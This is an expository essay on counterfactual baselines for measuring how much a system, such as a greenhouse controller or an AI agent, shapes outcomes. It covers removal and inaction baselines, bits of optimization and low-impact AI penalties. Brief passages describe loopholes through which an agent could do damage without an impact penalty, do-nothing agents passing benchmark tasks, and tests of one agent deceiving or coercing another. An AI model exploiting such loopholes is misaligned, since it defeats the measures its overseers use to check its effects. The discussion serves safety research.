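# Counterfactual baselines for measuring how much a system shapes outcomes

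## What a baseline is and why a measure of influence needs one

A baseline is an alternative course of events, compared with the actual one to measure the effect of a system such as a person, a thermostat or an AI. The system's influence on an outcome is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so measuring it requires specifying the alternative. Researchers in AI safety want such measurements to judge whether, and how strongly, a system steers the world towards some goal, and to design penalties that discourage an AI from disturbing its surroundings.

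The underlying point comes from statistics, where Holland (1986) wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A claim that A causes B almost always means that A causes B relative to some other condition that includes "not A". Experimenters call the two conditions the treatment and the control. For a single unit u, such as a pupil or a plot of land, Holland writes Yₜ(u) for the response under the treatment and Y꜀(u) for the response under the control, and defines the causal effect as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

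In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a novel arithmetic program, with a standard program as the control and a test score as the response. If the control were instead a year with no arithmetic at all, the same program would very likely show a much larger effect on the same child.

### Counterfactuals as experiments

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, such as what the pupil would have scored under the other program. Everyday speech leaves it vague how that condition came about and what else changed with it. Causal modelling removes the vagueness by defining an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value without changing how the other variables are determined.

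The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates a counterfactual with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low", keeps every other equation and solves again. The meat comes out rare. The gas level, which is a cause of the flame, stays high because the change affects only what depends on the flame. A randomized drug trial is meant to do the same with real people. A coin flip determines who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

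A baseline for a machine works the same way. Suppose someone wants to know how much difference a room-tidying robot makes. They set up a messy room, put the robot in and record the room's state an hour later. Then they recreate the same mess, leave the robot out and record the room's state again after an hour. The second record is the baseline.

Learning more about the robot need not reduce its measured influence. The experiment compares a run with the robot to a run without it. Learning more about the run with the robot doesn't change the result of the run without it, and the gap between the two may widen as easily as narrow. Some people object that the world goes only one way, so the better one knows the robot, the less sense it makes to speak of the room staying messy, and measured influence should shrink towards zero. The comparison addresses most of this objection. The rest is an objection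 to counterfactuals in general, and would apply equally to drug trials.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody can observe the same room with and without a robot at the same time. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. There are two ways around it, and both rest on untestable assumptions. One is to observe the room with and without the robot at different times and assume that the timing makes no difference. A person who flicks a switch similarly assumes that the light would otherwise have stayed off, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering on its own. The other is to take many rooms, put robots in some of them, and estimate the average causal effect, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), from the two group averages. This doesn't reveal the effect in any particular room. Neither method is much help for a system that acts once on a large part of the world, so the baseline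 has to come from a model of what would have happened without the system.

### Boundary, substitute and comparison

Anyone who measures a system's influence must choose where to draw the system's boundary, what to substitute for the system, and how to compare the two resulting distributions of outcomes. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem similarly for AI systems meant to change the world as little as possible. It uses a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model with which the AI predicts the effects of an action. It takes the boundary between the AI and the world as given.

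*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on prior commitments, including where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In an example the paper takes from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick held by a person belongs either with the person or with the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, for a learning program that runs on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. This choice changes quantities as basic as the program's best policy.

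When we measure influence, the boundary determines what the substitute replaces. If the stick is part of the person, removing the person removes the stick too; otherwise it stays on the ground for someone else to pick up. The purpose of the measurement often determines where the boundary should go, so Abel and colleagues' description of such commitments as arbitrary seems too strong for most practical purposes. A household deciding whether to buy the tidying robot should draw the boundary around everything that comes with the purchase, including any remote operator who takes over when the robot gets stuck, while an engineer comparing two versions of the robot's software should draw it around the software.

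When most people speak of a baseline, they mean the substitute. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) divides the world into an agent and an environment, then chooses a reference agent for comparison, which could be one that never does anything. The default distribution is the probability of each outcome when the reference agent runs in the environment from the same starting point. An outcome here is the state of the world at a chosen time.

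A reference agent follows a policy, a rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. In an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a mouse's policy is to notice which side a piece of cheese is on and move towards it with probability 0.8. A mouse that goes left or right with equal probability, wherever the cheese is, follows the uniformly random policy, and MacDermott and colleagues give this kind of behaviour a score of zero.

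If nothing takes the system's place, the baseline is the world carrying on without it, and there is no replacement policy to specify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, model this case with a separate set of probabilities for how each state of the world leads to the next when nobody deploys the agent. They chose this reference because much of the existing theory measures an AI against the best possible performance. An agent can fall well short of the best and still leave people better off than they would have been without it, so a comparison with the optimum cannot separate a disappointing agent from a harmful one. Being without the agent can mean either that nobody ever switched it on or that it is running but gives an output that counts as doing nothing, such as an empty string. Naiff and Goel consider both cases.

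Whatever the substitute, everything outside the boundary should be the same in both runs, but experimenters do not always manage this. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports tests of how far one AI agent can sway another through persuasion, deception or coercion. In some of the tests, the baseline is how often Agent B approves a proposal when nobody has prompted Agent A to exert undue influence. But the baseline runs stop at Agent B's first decision, while the prompted runs continue after Agent B says no. Part of the measured influence therefore comes from Agent B having more chances to say yes, as the paper acknowledges.

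Research on training data offers a parallel. To measure how much a single training example influenced a language model, researchers must specify what happens to the example in the alternative case (for instance, it gets more weight) and whether the alternative model is produced by full retraining or by a small local update. According to *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), two such specifications can produce different rankings of the same examples without either ranking being wrong, because the rankings answer different counterfactual questions.

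### Two ways of comparing

Turning two distributions of outcomes into one number requires a standard for judging which outcomes are better. The weakest useful standard is a preference ordering, which only ranks the outcomes from worst to best. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it also measures how much better one outcome is than another.

With a utility function the natural comparison is the difference in expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

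expected-utility difference = E[utility with the system] − E[utility under the baseline]

This is Holland's average causal effect with utility as the response. It is positive if the system improved matters on average and negative if it made them worse. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the difference, because the constant cancels. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the difference by ten, so the measure is good for comparing systems by a single standard but poor for comparing systems that pursue different goals.

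The other comparison needs only a preference ordering and a default distribution. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed asking how improbable it would be to do at least this well without the optimizer, and expressing the answer in bits:

bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached, under the baseline)

If eight outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and a system reaches the second best, the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit means the baseline probability is half as large. If the system's results vary, its score is the average number of bits over the outcomes it produces.

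In the tidying robot example, the score depends heavily on the default distribution. If a room left to itself would end up tidy with probability 1/2,048, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. In a shared flat where somebody else would have tidied the room half the time, the same robot scores 1 bit for the same work. If the room could never become tidy without the robot, the baseline probability would be zero and the score infinite, so people who use the measure usually give every outcome at least a small probability.

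Yudkowsky describes the quantity as how surprised one would be by the outcome, assuming there was no optimization process. This doesn't specify what was there instead, and the essay uses more than one baseline. Yudkowsky mostly compares the outcome with a random selection from the space of outcomes. But when discussing why people find machines unimpressive, he says that human observers presume a base level of intelligence, so solutions that seem obvious to them get almost no credit.

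The two formulas can give different answers about which system had more influence, even with the baseline held fixed. Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline probability of one third.

| System | Expected-utility difference | Bits of optimization, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always reaches the outcome worth 3 | +0.67 | 0.58 |
| Reaches 4 half the time and 0 half the time | −0.33 | 0.79 |

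The gambler is the stronger optimizer when measured in bits, although its outcomes are worse on average than the baseline's. A score in bits can't fall below zero, so a system that does damage gets a low score rather than a negative one.

An ordering alone could not have compared these two systems. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* illustrates this with a choice between an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes and a gamble on the second and fourth. A ranking isn't enough to determine which is preferable. Converting ranks into bits supplies numbers, but those numbers depend on the default distribution. When influence is measured in bits, the baseline therefore sets how much each step up the ranking is worth, as well as where zero lies.

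### The greenhouse example

We can compare the baselines with one small example. An automatic controller regulates a greenhouse of eight plants on a frosty night. It has four options, and it heats the greenhouse all night.

| What the controller does | Plants saved |
| --- | --- |
| Heats at the right hours | 8 |
| Heats all night | 6 |
| Does nothing | 2 |
| Opens the vents | 0 |

Utility is the number of plants saved. If no controller is installed, a backup thermostat runs and saves 7 of the 8 plants. Of eight typical human keepers, two save all 8 plants, five save 6 and one saves 2. The boundary includes only the controller, not the heater, the vents or the backup thermostat.

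The removal baseline is the same night in a greenhouse where nobody ever installed the controller, so the backup thermostat runs. In the inaction baseline, the controller is installed but does nothing from the start. In the random baseline, the controller's action is drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as one that gives all four actions equal odds. In the typical-agent baseline, an ordinary keeper drawn from the eight runs the greenhouse.

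## Comparing with a world without the system

The removal baseline compares what actually happened with what would have happened if the system were absent and everything else followed its usual rules. In the greenhouse, the controller saved six plants, but the backup thermostat would have saved seven, so the difference is 6 − 7 = −1 and the owner would have been better off without the controller. In bits, the controller scores 0, because at least six plants were certain to be saved without it.

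The comparison should be with a world that never had the system. If the controller were removed only at midnight, the greenhouse would still be warm from the evening's heating, and the comparison would miss that part of the controller's effect. The longer a system has been in place, the more guesswork it takes to describe the world without it. This is easy for a controller installed last week, but if the controller has run the greenhouse for ten years, the owner may have bought more delicate plants because of it, and the analyst has to work out which plants would be there otherwise.

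The best argument for this baseline is that it shows whether the system's existence made a difference, which people often need to know. A buyer chooses between a greenhouse with the controller and one without it, and an AI company chooses between releasing a model and keeping it back. Neither is considering a machine that sits idle or presses buttons at random. The removal baseline also needs no definition of doing nothing, and it counts all the system's effects, including the reactions of people who notice it.

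### An AI that never came on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a removal baseline to define what it means for an AI to have little effect. It compares the world in which the AI turns on with the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning it on. Each side of the comparison is a probability distribution over possible worlds, conditional on whether the AI turns on.

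Conditioning on an event only makes sense if the event has some chance of happening, and people who have built an AI are almost certain to switch it on. So Armstrong and Levinstein send the switch-on signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a small chance of blocking it. They call the signal's arrival X. The chance of not-X can be tiny, because the probability of an outcome given not-X doesn't depend on how likely not-X was.

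A conditional probability reflects whatever the condition is evidence for, as well as what it causes. If an AI stayed off because its maker went bankrupt, comparing the worlds with and without the AI would mix the effects of its absence with those of the bankruptcy. The noisy wire helps avoid this problem, much as a coin flip does in a drug trial, because very little else depends on whether some gas blocks a signal. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a causal counterfactual might suit some purposes better, but they use conditional probability for simplicity.

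A very unlikely failure would make people suspicious. The engineers would probably doubt their estimates and try the switch again, and then not-X would be a world in which the AI started a few hours late. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote and leave the details to other work. Anyone who uses the removal baseline must also decide whether the deletion rules out later attempts to install the system, or successors taking its place.

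Comparing the two distributions also takes some care. Every possible world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so each exact world has probability zero under one of the two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is therefore infinite. Removing a machine also slightly shifts the particles around it, and chaotic processes such as the weather amplify the shift.

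Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of readings, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v stands for one complete set of readings, one of their measures of impact is the largest gap in probability for any v:

impact = max over v of |P(v given X) − P(v given not-X)|

The list has to leave out anything directly connected to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the whole county's electricity consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

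Working with probabilities also keeps lucky accidents from counting as large impacts. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. Without the AI, Bob might have won. But many minor things could have swung such an election, so nobody could have predicted which way the AI's presence would tip it. The probability of each result is therefore about the same with or without the AI, and the measured impact is low.

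Another way to compare the worlds is to ask how easily someone could tell them apart later. *Reduced impact AI*, a forum post with a similar switch, takes the probability of some later evidence if the AI existed and divides it by the probability of the same evidence if the AI never existed. A ratio close to 1 means that the evidence barely helps us tell whether there was an AI. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. If we can't tell from everything we know today whether this person lived, their impact was probably very low.

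### A world with no agent deployed

Marklund and colleagues build the removal baseline into the rules by which the world changes. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a fixed set of states. Each action the agent could take has a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. One more matrix, P∅, gives these probabilities for a world without the agent, in which people and nature act by themselves, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available.

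The baseline value is the expected total reward under P∅:

V∅ = E[r(S₁) + γr(S₂) + γ²r(S₃) + …]

Here r(S) is how good the designer considers state S to be, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later states less weight. The expectation also averages over the designer's uncertainty. The designer may not know exactly how the world works and, even when they know what they want, may not have had time to write it down precisely.

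If an agent's expected reward is below V∅, its designer would have done better not to deploy it. Marklund and colleagues call such performance detrimental, but they don't think this is enough to make it catastrophic, because a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below V∅. To say how bad a shortfall is, they need a second reference point. The worst achievable value is a poor choice because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would do, whereas the usual worry about AI is that it will do great damage while pursuing something unrelated to what people want. They compare such damage to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much better than if people had set out to torture them.

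Their second reference point is orthogonal value, V⊥, the expected reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the reward function and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

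V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

The threshold equals the baseline value at η = 0. At η = 1, the agent has eliminated all of the advantage the world would otherwise have had over one arranged without regard to anyone's wishes.

Much of this advantage comes from what people have already built. In the game Minecraft, a human player might spend a long time building a city out of blocks before an AI joins in. Marklund and colleagues consider a game world with a billion cells and 440 types of block. A state drawn uniformly at random from all possible arrangements would almost certainly contain no fine buildings or parks. It would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player detests, such as a city of giant spiders for someone with a phobia of them, so orthogonal value is still far above the worst case. The core of a Python program for the uniform distribution is only 12 symbols long, and Marklund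 and colleagues argue that no program that short is likely to describe a decent city.

They calculate both values for a toy world whose state is a square on a 48-by-48 grid. Reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. Past human activity has brought the state fairly close to the best square, and without the agent, human activity moves it one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to be near one as the other.

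An agent that froze this world in its starting state would score about 4.1. That is 47 percent of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value, or almost half a catastrophe, although the agent has destroyed nothing that existed when it arrived. The score is this low because the agent is compared with a world that would have kept improving. In a world that was already getting worse, an agent could do a lot of damage and still score above the baseline.

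The definition is only meaningful if the baseline value is above the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases, but they describe a contrived exception in which the starting state is near the worst square and human activity tends to make things worse. Orthogonal value depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

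In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) used a lower reference point that did not involve programming languages. They called it "primordial value", the best expected result of having a very capable agent pursue a reward function that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Its weakness is that it depends on what such an agent would manage to do in a particular environment, which may be far from obvious.

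### Why absence differs from inaction

A world with no agent differs from a world in which the agent does nothing, though the two are easy to confuse. Naiff and Goel treat both as versions of an inaction baseline. The earlier paper by Marklund and colleagues gives an example where the two have the same result. People manage the energy grid software at a utility company, and a superintelligent coding agent becomes available. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the value it had under human management.

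This is right as long as the company's engineers carry on as before. If the company moved them to other work when the agent arrived, an idle agent would leave nobody looking after the software. The same thing happens in the greenhouse. An installed controller that does nothing still keeps the backup thermostat from running, so two plants survive instead of seven. We can split the controller's total effect into the effect of its actions and the effect of its presence:

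total effect = (actual − inaction) + (inaction − removal)

−1 = (6 − 2) + (2 − 7)

Heating all night saved four plants compared with doing nothing, while the controller's presence led to the loss of five. An engineer working on the heating program would want to know about the four plants saved, but the owner, who has to decide whether to keep the controller, should care about the net loss of one.

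People can also react to an AI's presence. To keep this out of the measurement, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside can't see whether it is on. Any visible effect then has to come from the AI's decisions. This works until the AI does something useful, which shows people that it is on. News that it did anything at all might spread and influence AI research or economic policy, so the AI has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

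One of their remedies is to put something else in the box, such as a person or a chatbot, that can produce a sensible message if the AI stays off. A sensible message then no longer shows that the AI is on. But this also changes the baseline from silence to the message that the person or chatbot would produce.

### The bottle cap

A system can make a large difference just by existing, without steering towards anything. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan discusses definitions under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. He counts Yudkowsky's among them. His counterexample is the lid on a bottle of water, without which the water would probably evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over. If an open bottle had a 1 in 64 chance of keeping its water, the lid would score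 6 bits for keeping it in. Filan thinks the lid isn't optimising anything. It is a rigid object, and whoever designed it was the optimiser.

Filan admits that this isn't a very compelling counterexample. On his reading, Yudkowsky's definition excludes anything that is easier to describe as something other than an optimiser, and a lid is easy to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan is uncomfortable with this exclusion, because a system might optimise in a complicated and imperfect way that someone could still predict from its source code. His second example, his liver, avoids the exclusion because it is hard to describe. Without his liver he would be dead and earning nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower, but it would still be odd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

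People who agree that the bottle cap is not an optimiser disagree about what it lacks. Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that someone could tell whether a program optimises by inspecting it before running it. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess in the direction that improves its score, would qualify because one can see from the procedure that each step brings an improvement. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a definition of this kind from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Under that definition, an optimiser must search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system, which a bottle cap doesn't do.

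Others look at what the cap can do. One commenter on Filan's post imagines a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in a much narrower range of circumstances. Another commenter points out that the cap senses nothing and can behave in only one way. This would also explain the liver example, since the liver senses the blood but not the bank account.

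In *The ground of optimization*, Flint objects that water that gets out of a capped bottle has no tendency to go back in. He doesn't think there is an answer to whether the liver is an optimiser, just as there is none to whether the fuel pump is the part of a car responsible for its motion.

These explanations give the same answer for the cap but differ on other devices. An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature, can behave in two ways and corrects disturbances, but it doesn't search through plans. It would count as an optimiser if sensing and responding were enough, but not if internal search were necessary. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the problem, lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases and says there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

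Another commenter suggested that the removal test might support a weaker conclusion: a large effect shows that an optimiser produced the system, even if the system isn't one itself. Somebody designed the cap, for example, to keep water in. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be the product of something optimising the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. Requiring the optimiser to be among the system's causes rules out the crust. It doesn't fully resolve the case of Filan's liver, which natural selection did produce, but which affects his income only by keeping him healthy.

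The removal test can also fail in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go fairly well and choosing his moves to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, even though he is trying to win. The greenhouse controller and its backup thermostat are in the same position. (The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which someone freely decides to do something that a hidden device would otherwise have forced them to do.)

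One reply to the Go example is that if Filan wants his side to win, he fails to optimise for that goal by not letting Shin play. He may still be optimising strongly for something else, such as winning by himself. The person who made this reply concedes that it works poorly when players are mistaken about their situation, and Filan doesn't know that Shin is there.

I think the removal baseline gives sensible answers here about the effect of the cap or the player existing, because the water does depend on the cap and Filan's side would do better without him. But it is a mistake to infer from this what the cap or the player is aiming at.

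### Finding the system to remove

Abram Demski, who came up with the bottle cap example, has a more basic objection to such baselines. In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport. One might measure how much the friend is optimising by comparing the result with a baseline in which the friend turns at random.

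Demski points out that the visitor's own beliefs don't supply this baseline. The visitor is unsure about the turns but believes that the friend knows the way, so they expect to arrive whichever turns they imagine. To imagine getting lost, the visitor has to forget that the friend is competent while keeping their other beliefs about the world. Demski finds this artificial. It may be clear how to do it in many cases, but he suspects that a general procedure would need some sort of agency detector to pick out the agent, so one would have to find the agent before measuring it.

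The friend in this example behaves randomly instead of disappearing, but deletion raises the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster knows from years of records that the plants in a greenhouse usually survive a frost. Some of this is due to the glass and some to the controller. To predict what would happen without the controller, the forecaster has to know which expectations to drop, and may not be able to tell from the records alone.

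Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking whether a suspected agent is one than for finding agents. That is good enough for the many purposes where we already know which system to remove. Armstrong and Levinstein know which wire turns their AI on, and the designer in Marklund and colleagues' model knows which agent to leave undeployed.

This comparison helps less with the problem that led Filan to write about bottle caps. He worried that people might train a neural network to choose good actions without realising that it had started doing optimisation of its own. They then wouldn't know which part to remove. They could delete one part at a time to see which deletions make the network perform much worse, but this would pick out any part the network depends on, just as it would pick out Filan's liver.

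## Comparing with a system that does nothing

An analyst can leave a system in place, rather than deleting it, and replace everything it does with a null action, usually called a no-op. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. In the inaction baseline, the system takes a no-op at every step from the start, while the rest of the world follows its usual rules.

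The best reason to use this baseline is that it separates the effects of the system's choices from the effects of its presence. The effects of its presence appear in both runs and cancel, which in the greenhouse leaves the four plants that heating saved. The baseline is also fairly easy to test, because an engineer can send no-ops to the same installation instead of imagining a greenhouse whose owner never bought a controller. When a test is impossible, the analyst needs a model. Krakovna and colleagues worked with small grid worlds and had a perfect simulator for predicting the result of each no-op.

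An action that looks idle may not be a no-op. In Marklund and colleagues' grid world, an agent could freeze the world by choosing "stay", one of its five actions, at every step. If the agent were switched off, people could go on improving the world.

### What counts as nothing

The outcome when a system sends no commands depends on the equipment around it. If the greenhouse heater turns off when the controller sends no command, two plants survive. But some devices keep carrying out the last command they received. If the heater worked this way and was on at dusk, it would stay on all night and six plants would survive. The measured effect of deliberately heating all night would then fall from four plants to zero.

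For a system that produces text or predictions, the null action could be an empty message, though silence can be informative, as it is from a smoke alarm. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested AI agents that had to write their predictions to a file before their budget ran out. The scoring program replaced missing predictions with an empty string on one task, a random label on another and a confidence of 0.5 on a third. None of these substitutes carries any information about the case in question.

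Neural network researchers face the same choice when they switch off a component to see how much it matters. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, some set the component's value to zero, others use its average over the training data or add random noise, and there is no consensus on best practice. The paper proposes replacing the value with the constant that lets the rest of the network perform best, so the component gets credit only for what no constant could provide. By this standard, a controller that heats all night would get no credit, because a heater stuck on would save as many plants.

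### Freezing the output

Another option is to freeze the system's output at its actual values. The system then does what it did before but no longer responds to anything. Bostock uses this substitute in a measure of optimization for causal networks, in which the values of earlier variables determine those of later ones.

The measure divides the network into a system and its surroundings and compares three runs. Run W is what actually happens. For run X, one slightly changes a variable in the surroundings that depends on no other variable, such as the starting temperature of a room, and recalculates everything downstream, including the system's behaviour. Run Y starts with the same change, but every variable in the system keeps its value from W, and one recalculates only the surroundings. If w, x and y are the values of some later variable in the three runs, the score is

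Op = −log |(x − w) / (y − w)|

in the limit as the initial change shrinks to zero. The score is positive if the system's responses reduce the effect of the disturbance and negative if they amplify it. No utility function or default distribution is necessary.

In run W of Bostock's first example, a thermostat cools a room from 35 degrees towards 25. At each step it removes 1 percent of the gap it measured one step earlier. Runs X and Y start 0.001 degrees warmer. In X the thermostat cools slightly harder, and after 100 steps about 37 percent of the extra warmth is left. In Y it repeats its cooling from W, so all of the extra warmth is left. The score is −ln 0.37, or about 1 in natural-log units, and it rises over time. Doubling the strength of the cooling roughly doubles the score.

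With an idle thermostat, the room would stay at 35 degrees, so the real thermostat would get credit for the whole ten-degree fall. A frozen thermostat would also bring the room down to about 25 degrees, so the real one gets credit only for its response to the disturbance. Comparing with a frozen system also gives the bottle cap a sensible score of 0, because if someone pours in slightly more water before closing the bottle, the extra water stays there whether or not the cap is frozen.

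The measure works less well for a system that is already doing all it can. While a room is far too warm, a realistic thermostat runs the cooling at full power, and a tiny amount of extra warmth doesn't change that. Runs X and Y are then identical, so the thermostat scores 0 during the stage when it cools the room most. Bostock gets a more sensible figure by adding up the reduction over a wide range of starting temperatures. For a thermostat that can change the temperature by one degree per unit of time, the total after ten units is about 20 degrees, which is the width of the range of temperatures it can bring to the target in that time. The score also fluctuates wildly in chaotic systems.

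### When doing nothing means a crash

A cleaning robot that does nothing just stands still, but a system that has to keep steering can cause harm by doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. Missing one command for a twentieth of a second might do no harm. But to capture delayed effects, an analyst has to follow the baseline forward with the agent still doing nothing, which means the car leaves the road.

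Suppose the agent spills coffee in the car. An impact measure that counts losses relative to the baseline would record no loss, because the car would have crashed and spilled the coffee if the agent had done nothing. The agent could do as much damage as a crash without being penalized.

The same baseline gives ordinary driving a very high score. Suppose arriving with the coffee intact is worth 100, arriving with it spilled 99, and crashing 0. A careful driver then scores +100 and a clumsy one +99, almost all of it for staying on the road, which any licensed driver can do. The one-point difference remains only because both scores subtract the same baseline. If scores are measured in bits, the difference can disappear. If a car that nobody steers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of arriving, and would arrive with the coffee intact, both drivers score 10 bits.

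If the car is stationary at the start, an agent that does nothing from the beginning avoids the crash because the car never sets off. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this fails if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. They also describe a problem with predicting an action's effects by assuming the agent will do nothing afterwards. If the action is a jump, the prediction leaves out any preparation for landing. They suggest using the agent's own policy for the later steps instead.

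Both papers recommend a better default than the no-op, but neither has a general way to find one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the baseline car could follow the road, though they say it is hard to define such a default without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe, but this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in such settings.

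The problem is easier for a single product. A car manufacturer can specify that if the driving software fails, a simpler fallback system slows the car down and pulls over. But pulling over safely is a kind of driving, so the comparison measures how much better the software drives than the fallback. The result would change with a different fallback.

### When waiting is the best choice

A good warehouse guard who keeps watch through a quiet night scores zero, because nothing would have gone differently if the guard had done nothing. A colleague who slept through the shift also scores zero.

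Something similar happens in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. The scoring program checks the final state of a database and, on some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains certain text. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that quits immediately leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. Even a perfect agent can therefore beat it by only 62 percentage points on the airline tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 5 of the 115 retail tasks require neither a change to the database nor any output.

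Rescaling can correct the total. *Agent in a Bottle* divides an agent's gain over the uninformative answers by the largest possible gain, so a perfect agent scores 1 however well those answers do. This doesn't help with a single task on which doing nothing already earns a perfect score, because the largest possible gain is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Some people think waiting should score zero. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post that reviews several formulas, compares someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 with someone who already has $1,000,000 and does nothing. The commenter thinks the first person deserves more credit for optimization, although both end up equally rich. This is reasonable if the question is how much each person changed their wealth. But that change is a poor measure of skill, since the millionaire may have turned down a dozen bad investments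 that somebody else would have made.

One solution is to average the guard's effect over many nights. If burglars come on 1 night in 100 and the guard saves $50,000 worth of goods each time, the guard's expected effect is $500 a night, while the sleeping colleague's is zero. Another is to apply the idea behind Bostock's measure on a larger scale, by adding a burglar to the quiet night and comparing the guard's response with that of a guard who goes on sitting still. Neither method captures deterrence, because burglars would see a guard in the baseline as well. Measuring deterrence requires a comparison with a warehouse that has no guard.

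### Zero or infinite bits

When the baseline has only one possible outcome, a difference in expected utility is easy to calculate, but a score in bits is almost useless because it shows only whether the system beat the baseline, not by how much. On the frosty night in the greenhouse, doing nothing saves exactly two plants. The baseline probability of saving at least six is 0, so the controller's score is infinite. It would also be infinite if the controller had saved three plants, or all eight. Saving two or fewer would score 0 bits, because the baseline is certain to do at least that well.

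The usual remedy is to give every outcome a small probability, but then the score mostly reflects the probability chosen. The controller scores 10 bits if the analyst gives saving six or more plants a 1 in 1,024 chance, and about 20 bits if the analyst gives it a one in a million chance.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a formula that measures every utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score depends too much on the worst outcome, which can change the score even if it never happens. A commenter proposes measuring utility relative to the outcome of the null action instead. But if the null action is also the baseline, the baseline's expected utility becomes zero, and the formula divides by zero.

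Real uncertainty about the surroundings is a better source of probabilities. If the severity of the frost varies and at least six plants would survive under an idle controller on one night in eight, then saving six scores 3 bits. For a deterministic world, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests that the closest equivalent to these probabilities would be how often each state occurs in the long run under the reference agent, which here is idle.

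Lindner and colleagues propose a similar change to impact measures. They would compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, averaging over all disturbances from other sources. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

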